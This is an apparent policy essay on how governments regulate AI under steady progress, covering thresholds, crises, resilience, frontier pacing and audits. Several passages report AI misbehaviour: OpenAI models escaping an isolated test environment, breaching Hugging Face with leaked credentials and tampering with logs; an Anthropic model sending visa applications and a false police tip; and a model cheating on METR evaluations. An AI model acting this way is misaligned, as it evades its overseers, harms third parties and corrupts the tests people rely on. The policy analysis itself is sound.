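A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations counts as a systemic risk in the EU but falls below the threshold in California, New York and South Korea. Developers keep getting more capability from the same computing power, so the number of capable models between the EU threshold and the others is likely to grow. If the thresholds don't change, the EU's rules will cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, while California's could fail to cover some that would have been at the frontier a few years earlier.

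Freely downloadable models create another gap. The EU's duties apply to their developers if the models are powerful enough, but a fine has little effect on a company with no office, staff or sales in Europe. China's filing rules also do little to close the gap, because they cover services offered to the public inside China, not what foreigners do with a Chinese model.

The long wait for the high-risk rules leaves a gap in everyday matters such as hiring. If an AI system wrongly rejects a European for a job in 2027, that person can use the older laws on discrimination and data protection, but for most of that year the system's maker won't have to show that it managed the risk of such mistakes.

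### What governments could learn from each other

Different rules could also be useful, because nobody knows yet which ones work. The American judge Louis Brandeis argued similarly in 1932 that a single state could try a new policy without risk to the rest of the country. A single world law written in 2021 would have missed general-purpose models, since the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act that year had no chapter on them.

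Governments have already learned some things from experts, experience and each other. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked experts for advice, and legislators used the experts' report to write the law that passed. New York then adopted much of California's text. In its Omnibus, the EU states that experience with the parts of the AI Act already in force should inform the rest.

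These lessons are mostly about what legislators can agree on and what companies can tolerate. To learn whether a rule reduces harm, governments would need to compare results, which their present laws make difficult. They could start with incident reports. From January, New York will give companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. Within a year or two, officials could see whether the shorter deadline brings useful warnings or just hurried, incomplete reports. They would have to publish comparable figures and agree on what counts as an incident. For example, a stolen model that has hurt nobody would appear in the EU's figures but not in California's.

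## Do governments act when no crisis forces them to?

Governments sometimes regulate a technology before it causes a disaster, as the EU did with its AI Act and California did with its law on the largest AI developers. But rules made in calm periods are easy to weaken later. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, and Colorado replaced its AI law. In 2026 a series of alarming incidents made AI a central political issue in Washington, yet by early December Congress had not passed a law on the most advanced models.

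### Three ideas about late rules

The pacing problem is that law usually changes more slowly than technology. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues published a book on it in 2011. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* cites the AI Act, which took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, adds that even developers are very unsure what risks future AI will bring, so lawmakers can't simply legislate in advance.

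There is good evidence that legislatures are slow, but other parts of government can act quickly. In June 2026 the US government used existing powers to restrict two new Anthropic models within days of the launch of one of them. Courts can also apply old laws on fraud or negligence to a new product straight away. Even legislatures can hurry. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed its main coronavirus law in under a week. Much of the usual delay comes from disagreement and a lack of urgency.

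David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are clear, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Just Security's *The tragedy of AI governance* applies the Collingridge dilemma to AI and finds that most states worry more about regulating too much than too little.

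The evidence for Collingridge's dilemma comes mostly from case studies. They support his claim that entrenched technologies are hard to control better than his claim that harms are hard to foresee, since experts have often foreseen a harm decades before governments acted on it. Control could be even harder for AI than Collingridge imagined, because a model that thousands of people have downloaded cannot be recalled, while other entrenched technologies are expensive to replace but can be replaced. *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, lists the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as likely causes.

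Focusing events are sudden harms that open a chance for reform. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that major reforms happen when a pressing problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood come together, often only briefly. Chatham House, a London think tank, similarly expects that rapid progress on global AI rules may have to wait for a crisis. It cites the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the 2008 financial crash, which both led to rules that experts had long wanted. Governments adopted a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl.

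However, people remember the disasters that changed the law better than the ones that didn't. Thomas Birkland compared several kinds of disaster in *After Disaster* (1997) and found that they often draw attention but lead to new policy much less reliably. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later the US Senate rejected wider background checks on gun buyers.

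### The drug law that thalidomide rescued

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence that the drug was safe. In late 1961 doctors linked it to severe birth defects. It had harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide, but few in the United States. American newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962, and that October Congress tightened the drug laws with no votes against.

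Congress could act in three months because it already had a bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices, and the resulting bill was in serious trouble before the news broke. The scandal led Congress to pass it, but without Kefauver's measures on prices.

Only part of the final law was directly relevant to the thalidomide disaster. That part ended a rule that let companies sell a new drug if the FDA hadn't objected within a set time. But the law's most important new requirement was for companies to prove that their drugs work, and the problem with thalidomide was that it wasn't safe. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs. Other researchers have disputed how much of the fall the law caused, but few people now want to go back to selling drugs without proof that they work.

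### Lead and carbon dioxide

Leaded petrol had its own focusing event in October 1924, when five workers died after making the lead additive at a New Jersey refinery. Newspapers covered the deaths widely, and the manufacturer suspended sales the following spring. But a committee appointed by the surgeon general found no good grounds for a ban and called for more research. Sales resumed, and for the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research.

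The committee had looked for obvious poisoning in people such as garage workers and drivers. The greater harm came from small doses that millions of people breathed for years, and no family could prove that petrol had affected its own child. The US government began reducing the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers needed to meet smog rules. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, and regulators used this evidence to help justify much tighter limits. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

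Collingridge used leaded petrol as an example of entrenchment, because carmakers and refiners had designed engines and fuels around it. But doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, so ignorance doesn't explain the early decisions very well.

Climate change has also had early warnings and late action. Scientific advisers warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965, and governments agreed a climate treaty in 1992. Annual global emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Action has had some effect, and the EU has cut its own emissions by more than a third. But floods and heatwaves have other causes too, which weakens the pressure to act, and countries that pay to cut emissions share the benefit with everyone else.

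Some effects of AI would be just as hard to trace. If employers hire fewer graduates, no one can say which applicants would have got a job without AI. A large cyberattack would be more like thalidomide, with a clear date, identifiable victims and probably an inquiry. Governments that respond mainly to sudden harms are therefore likely to focus on cyberattacks and neglect job losses.

### Exhaust limits that tightened on schedule

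European rules on car exhaust became stricter over two decades without one large shock. The first "Euro" standard applied from 1992, and the EU had tightened it five times by 2014. Over that period the limit on soot from diesel cars fell by about 97%.

This was easier than regulating AI because engineers could measure the pollution and carmakers knew about each new limit years ahead. Once the first standard was in force, the EU also no longer had to decide whether to regulate, only how strict the next standard should be.

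The rules still had a serious weakness, because carmakers designed diesel cars to pass a laboratory test. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation found that modern diesels on the road emitted about seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The following year American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had been cheating on its tests. The EU was already preparing road tests before the scandal, and made them compulsory for new models in 2017. Steady regulation therefore worked best on what the test measured. AI rules that depend on tests could fail in the same way. METR had to reject its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much.

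### Mythos and the Hugging Face breach

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, the company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

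The European Commission's access deal, President Trump's testing order and the brief export controls of June all came without a new law, and only the export controls were compulsory.

The next alarm came on 16 July, when Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the models had got out of an isolated test environment and onto the open internet through a previously unknown software flaw. Sinha's *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026) adds that they used leaked credentials to reach Hugging Face's servers and tampered with logs.

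A Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the breach. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft was dated 13 July, before anyone outside had heard of the breach. Like Kefauver, the sponsors already had a proposal when the news broke.

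However, the bill might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Developers would have to report only a short list of serious events, and only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began during an evaluation.

OpenAI went further on its own. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains these models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These precautions are substantial but voluntary, and OpenAI could drop them without breaking any law written to require such measures.

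### From a resignation to a voluntary accord

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to slow automated AI development. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call.

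Congress paid attention to AI. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* describes a group of House Democrats who wanted to delay the pre-election recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. Solender's (2026) *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill.

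Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the slow progress to a lack of consensus and Trump's opposition to regulation. Talks between the parties in the Senate had also stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

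The White House chose a voluntary accord instead. On 29 September Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

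Ten days later Anthropic admitted that one of its models had sent 20 visa applications to the State Department during testing. An Anthropic model had also given police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. The White House task force responded that reporting such incidents was "not optional" for any AI company. But *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) notes that the task force didn't say how it would enforce the requirement or what the penalties would be.

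In December the task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. The commitments are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

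Congress had stronger proposals by then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Most measures in the strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would take effect only after 18 months, a long time at the current pace of AI progress. The committees were also fighting over which should lead, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026).

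### Was 2026 a crisis?

A crisis, as defined earlier, has to put AI at the top of the political agenda and force a decision. This definition makes 2026 hard to classify, because Congress's failure to pass a law becomes evidence that there was no crisis. It also makes it impossible to find that a government ignored a crisis. Looking at harm and attention separately is more informative.

The known harm from these incidents was small. The State Department processed none of the visa applications, and Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI for working with the company after the breach. Attention was much higher, at least in September, when AI dominated debate in Washington. On balance, 2026 was a year without a crisis, but it was far more anxious than most gradual scenarios describe. The incidents led to an American accord without penalties, whereas dangerous incidents in the British Augmented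 Growth scenario lead allied governments to agree on safety standards.

The year is therefore a fairly good test of whether warnings and near misses are enough to produce binding federal law. They haven't been so far, but only three months have passed since Coxon resigned, whereas Kefauver needed nearly three years and a disaster. Democrats, who have sponsored most of the strong bills, take control of Congress in January. But Sinha counts at least one wave of alarm about AI safety every year since 2023, and if this one fades like the others, the new bills could lose support too.

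### Waiting for evidence

When California was considering a strict AI safety bill in 2024, several of the state's members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom also called for rules based on evidence when he vetoed the bill. Asking for evidence is reasonable when a rule would be costly and hard to reverse.

Fear has produced badly aimed rules before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any description of bomb-making online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations removed most of these controls, and encryption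 became the basis of online shopping and banking.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which quotes the Californian objections, argues that too high a standard of evidence can lead governments to neglect risks. The companies hold much of the relevant evidence and may keep it private, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence, unless a law requires them to disclose it. A government that waits for proof before requiring disclosure could therefore wait a long time.

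Steady progress makes waiting even more tempting. Suppose each new model is 30% better than the last at some dangerous task. No single release seems to justify a new law, but after nine releases the ability has grown more than tenfold. *Radical Optionality* makes the related point that uncertainty about AI tempts governments to delay, though delay also has risks.

Both sides are partly right, because rules differ in how much harm they do if the fear behind them is mistaken. An unnecessary duty to report incidents wastes some staff time, while an unnecessary ban could keep a useful medical tool from patients for years, so it makes sense to demand much stronger evidence for the ban. Waiting for a disaster doesn't guarantee a good rule. Chatham House observes that past crises have often produced some kind of governance, but not reliably good governance, and that the result depends heavily on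 what people prepared beforehand.

### Why preparation gets neglected

Preparation also includes resilience, which is society's capacity to limit, absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest why the US government has invested so little in it. To protect hospitals, schools and power grids from AI-assisted hacking, Congress must provide money, federal agencies must cooperate, and many local organisations must improve their own defences. American government does this kind of work badly because it has accumulated so many procedures and points at which someone can block a decision.

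Restricting AI companies is much simpler than building resilience. A president can often do it without Congress, and the burden falls mainly on the businesses that created the risk, which many people find morally satisfying. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore expect governments that neglect resilience to eventually take more drastic action, such as nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They think this would be more burdensome than resilience and less effective, because one breakthrough that made powerful models cheap to train could defeat it.

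The events of 2026 fit their account well. The fastest federal actions came from the executive branch and targeted a few companies, while Congress failed to pass even the transparency and auditing rules that people on both sides of the argument support. But American procedure can't be the whole explanation. A British government with a majority can usually get its bills through Parliament, yet Chatham House notes that Britain shifted its focus from the AI regulation it had promised to American investment.

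How people vote may matter as much as procedure. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, even though a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. A government that pays for better hospital defences against AI-assisted hacking would face the same problem, because patients don't notice an attack that fails.

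## Which kinds of governance suit steady progress?

Steady progress gives governments time to prepare. The kinds of governance that suit it are defences that work no matter who has powerful AI, and rules that officials can revise as AI changes. Restricting who can have powerful AI, or how fast companies develop it, can give governments more time, but people disagree about how much restriction is worth the drawbacks.

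### Resilience or restriction

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made an early case for resilience. They argued that as more developers build advanced AI, it gets harder to control which systems exist and who has them, and that the controls also get in the way of useful applications. They wanted governments to put more effort into reducing the harm AI does once it has spread.

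Narayanan and Kapoor went further in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want governments to make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks and to reject nonproliferation. Their resilience measures fall into four groups:

- Measures that strengthen society in general, such as protecting a free press and fair labour markets.
- Measures that make good policy and technical defences possible, such as research funding, transparency rules and technical experts in government.
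- Specific defences that help whatever AI turns into, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting, and help for software developers to find flaws with AI before attackers do.
- Measures that help if AI stays a normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, such as open-weight releases, more competition, and several regulators instead of one.

A practical objection to nonproliferation is that many people already know how to build capable AI and training keeps getting cheaper, so a government that wanted to keep such AI scarce would have to watch more and more people.

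They also argue that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If most hospitals and banks relied on the same two or three approved models, an attacker who found a flaw in one could exploit it against every user of that model, as computer worms did with flaws in Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that had counted on keeping AI scarce would also have few other defences if somebody stole a model.

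This argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call American export controls on chips a modest intervention, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about the economy but not about safety. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, noted that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, as one would expect with a normal technology. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Thompson was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, because AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't expect. He thought this could justify "extraordinary" rules to stop companies from selling overly dangerous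 products.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, even if a company may need years to reorganise around AI. Their case therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers. Their example is fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until it crashes. Fuzzers have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them because they knew their own systems better than outsiders did.

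The example is only partly reassuring. A fuzzer finds a flaw, but someone usually still has to work out how to exploit it, and Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview had made a real jump in exploiting flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition either, especially for schools, hospitals and power grids.

They don't rule out restrictions, but they want stronger reasons for "extraordinary" ones. An extraordinary restriction targets expected harms rather than past ones, limits people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency powers. The American export controls of June 2026 had all three features, since officials responded to an expected risk, cut off ordinary customers along with any attackers, and acted alone. A law that requires companies to report incidents has almost none of these features.

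The test fits misuse better than loss of control. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no outside criminal was involved, and a rule for OpenAI would have restricted the organisation responsible.

### Using the time before AI spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposes a way to combine delay with resilience. Her starting point is that building the most capable AI gets more expensive every year, while matching any given level of capability quickly gets cheaper. Something that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming computer in a couple of years. A government can therefore keep track of the frontier, where few companies can afford to compete, but it can't expect a given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, to stay scarce for long.

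Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before such an ability spreads. In that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could help power companies improve their security, build the newest AI into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic.

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by only months, which leaves little time to prepare before anyone can download a similar model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability. The gap in general ability is smaller. In December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best public closed ones. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the lag in hacking ability held, attackers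 could expect a downloadable model of similar strength by October or November.

Six months is usually enough time to fix software, but not to get everyone to install the fix. In March 2017 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used the same flaw, and Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts. Legislation is even slower. Most of the SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the American bills, would take effect after 18 months, nearly three times as long as the buffer. To use a buffer this short, a government would need to have the money, staff and legal powers in place before the buffer began.

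Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep the most capable models private for a while, and researchers can get better at predicting which dangerous abilities are coming. For example, if a company found a new hacking ability in a model three months before release and told defenders at once, a buffer of six or seven months would become nine or ten.

Toner acknowledges that this approach could fail. A new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer, or several new threats might arrive within a few years. Toner is also much less optimistic that adaptation would work against AI that escapes human control, because people have no experience dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

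### Slowing the frontier

Leaders of the AI companies have proposed slowing AI progress to gain time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he set out five principles for legislation but still opposed a pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

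Stanton (2026) describes the five principles in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. A waiting period would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the law would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

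Amodei suggests that a company might wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a company produced such a model every four months and stopped all work on the next one during a 90-day wait, each cycle would take seven months and progress would slow by about 43%. But staff would carry on with the older model, so the real slowdown would be smaller, and close to zero if the new model added little. The wait would therefore slow a company most when recursive self-improvement was closest, as Amodei intends.

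Anthropic already waits 14 days, which on the same assumptions slows it by at most about 10%. According to Stanton, the company has also put off training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work.

At the end of November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a related proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would pass each limit only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, dismisses this as a fancy way to have no limits. That is a fair worry unless someone outside the companies decides when the safeguards are sufficient.

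Any limit also needs a measure, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the one that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

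Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. Mowshowitz also quotes a METR staff member who thinks it is much better than counting computing power, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in reply but pointed out serious problems with using loss as the measure. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss measures a model after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. Loss therefore misses much of what makes a model capable. It is also easy to game, and limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company close to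 the limit could, for example, cut the first stage short and use the saved computing power for the second.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other measures: the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These are closer to what people worry about, but harder to compare between companies. Since each measure has different weaknesses, it would be harder to game several at once than to game one.

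Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that Anthropic made an earlier call for a pause days after filing to go public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the race between companies is dangerous, but objects that Anthropic is winning it and that the industry shouldn't police itself. Amodei has since written that "no one should trust self-regulation" as a complete solution.

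Looking at whom each rule would burden is more useful than guessing at motives. A speed limit that makes companies wait before using a much stronger model would burden the leading companies most, because only they have such models. Under licensing, mandatory testing would cost a small newcomer more relative to its income, and a power to block releases could favour companies that sell closed models over those that give models away. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore stronger against licensing than against a speed limit.

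Slowing the frontier could also shorten adaptation buffers. Suppose the leading companies were due to reach some hacking ability in June 2027 and open-weight developers in December. If the leaders slow by three months and the others don't, defenders get three months' warning instead of six. Amodei wants to prevent this by blocking China's access to advanced chips and data centres, protecting models from theft, and stopping rivals from training on the output of American models. A speed limit for American companies would therefore depend on some of the restrictions that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to fail.

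### Rules that can change with the technology

A rule that fits AI one year may not fit it the next. One remedy is an expiry date, after which a law lapses unless the legislature renews it. A milder remedy is scheduled review, which requires officials to report on how the law is working but changes nothing automatically.

The temporary powers in Britain's coronavirus law of March 2020 were due to expire after two years, and MPs voted every six months on whether to keep them. MPs kept them every time, but ministers dropped some powers early and most of the rest expired on schedule. In the United States, Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

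Expiry dates force a decision about whether to renew a policy, but they don't ensure that anyone reconsiders it. They suit emergency restrictions, whose supporters should have to keep making the case for them. They are riskier for basic duties such as incident reporting, because a deadlocked legislature could let a useful rule lapse by accident.

The EU's AI Act relies on review, requiring the European Commission to consider each year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. The Commission can add a high-risk use itself, within limits, but a new ban requires new legislation.

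Numbers in a law go out of date especially fast. California's vetoed 2024 bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, according to *Radical Optionality*, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying one of the best reasoning systems. Changing the figure would have required another bill. *Radical Optionality* recommends letting a regulator, overseen by elected politicians, define which models count as frontier models, because an agency can update its definition faster.

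The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations shows how hard it is to choose the right update. EU negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, when very few models had reached it. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports Sacks's complaint that an American draft bill with the same threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

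But whether the threshold is now too low depends on its purpose. If the EU wants to cover only frontier models, the threshold has to rise with the computing power used in the largest training runs, which has grown roughly fourfold a year. If it wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall, because developers need less and less computing power to reach the same performance. The table assumes that this requirement halves every eight months, the rate that Anson Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

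| Date | Threshold that follows the frontier | Threshold that follows a fixed ability |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| December 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| December 2025 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| December 2026 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^23 |

After three years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 1,400. The EU's number, which was still 10^25 in December 2026, now lies between them. It covers many models far from the frontier and excludes smaller ones that may be as capable as the models it was meant to cover.

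The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold, or accept a developer's argument that a model above it is safe. These powers help, but no single number can determine both which companies must test their models and what else those companies must do. A law could use computing power for the first decision and test results for the second.

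American export controls on powerful computers show how regular updating can help rules keep up with technology. The limit on computer performance became so outdated that in 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer as one that the US government classed as a weapon. Officials raised the limit repeatedly, which kept ordinary computers from needing special permission for export. But in 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that officials hadn't adequately justified the latest increase. In 2006 officials replaced the unit used to measure performance.

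Categories can also go out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a law may treat all AI in hiring or insurance as high-risk, whether it makes important decisions or only reads scanned forms.

### Learning through trials and tests

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product on a limited scale while the regulator watches, sometimes with particular rules relaxed. The company learns what the regulator will accept, and the regulator sees how the product works before writing rules for it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened an influential sandbox for financial technology in 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024) that firms raised about 15% more capital after joining.

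This shows that investors like sandboxes, but not that customers were safer or that the regulator wrote better rules. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI, but it is too early to judge their results. Much also depends on which rules a sandbox can relax. The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* argues that an American bill would use the sandbox idea to allow broad federal deregulation.

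A company or government can also decide in advance what it will do if a test reveals a dangerous ability. Karnofsky (2024) helped to popularise these "if-then commitments". For example, a developer might promise that if its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model without strong safeguards. Such commitments are attractive when progress is gradual because people who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive, or whether it will, can still agree on what to do if it does. Until then, the rule requires little beyond testing.

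Anthropic acted on such a commitment in May 2025. It couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical knowledge make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with stronger protection against misuse and theft. The company was right to treat an unclear result as a reason for caution. But a company can rewrite its own commitments, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. A law could make such promises harder to drop, but only if the tests were good enough to support a legal duty. Good tests are more difficult to design when models cheat on them or recognise that they are being tested.

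### Finding out what is going on

All these rules depend on good information, and the companies have most of it. Incident reporting is a fairly cheap way for governments to get more. Aviation has the best-known example. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake, narrowly avoided a crash and reported it to their company, but pilots at other airlines never heard about it.

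In 1976 the US government set up a confidential reporting system for aviation safety. NASA runs it so that crews don't have to report to their own regulator. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system has collected around two million reports and sends out warnings based on them. Flying has become much safer since then, but nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the reports, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved.

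California's law on large AI developers applies the same idea. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as an answer to an "evidence dilemma" much like the one Collingridge described. The law lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. Illinois and New York have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's officials don't have to publish their first summary of incidents until 2027, so there is little public evidence yet about whether the reports are useful. The law also punishes companies that fail to report, but doesn't give those that do report anything like the protection pilots get.

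Outside audits can check whether companies tell the truth. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the law require each frontier developer to engage at least one independent evaluator, and the White House accord already includes a promise to hire an auditor. But audits have a mixed record. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring software for bias, and to publish the result. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so nobody can tell how many of the others were breaking it.

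Auditors may also be lenient with the companies that pay them. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026) compares licensed AI verifiers to credit-rating agencies, which had the same conflict of interest.

There is good evidence that a different design reduces this problem. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, where each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. For a random selection of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Under the White House accord, by contrast, each AI company hires its own auditor.

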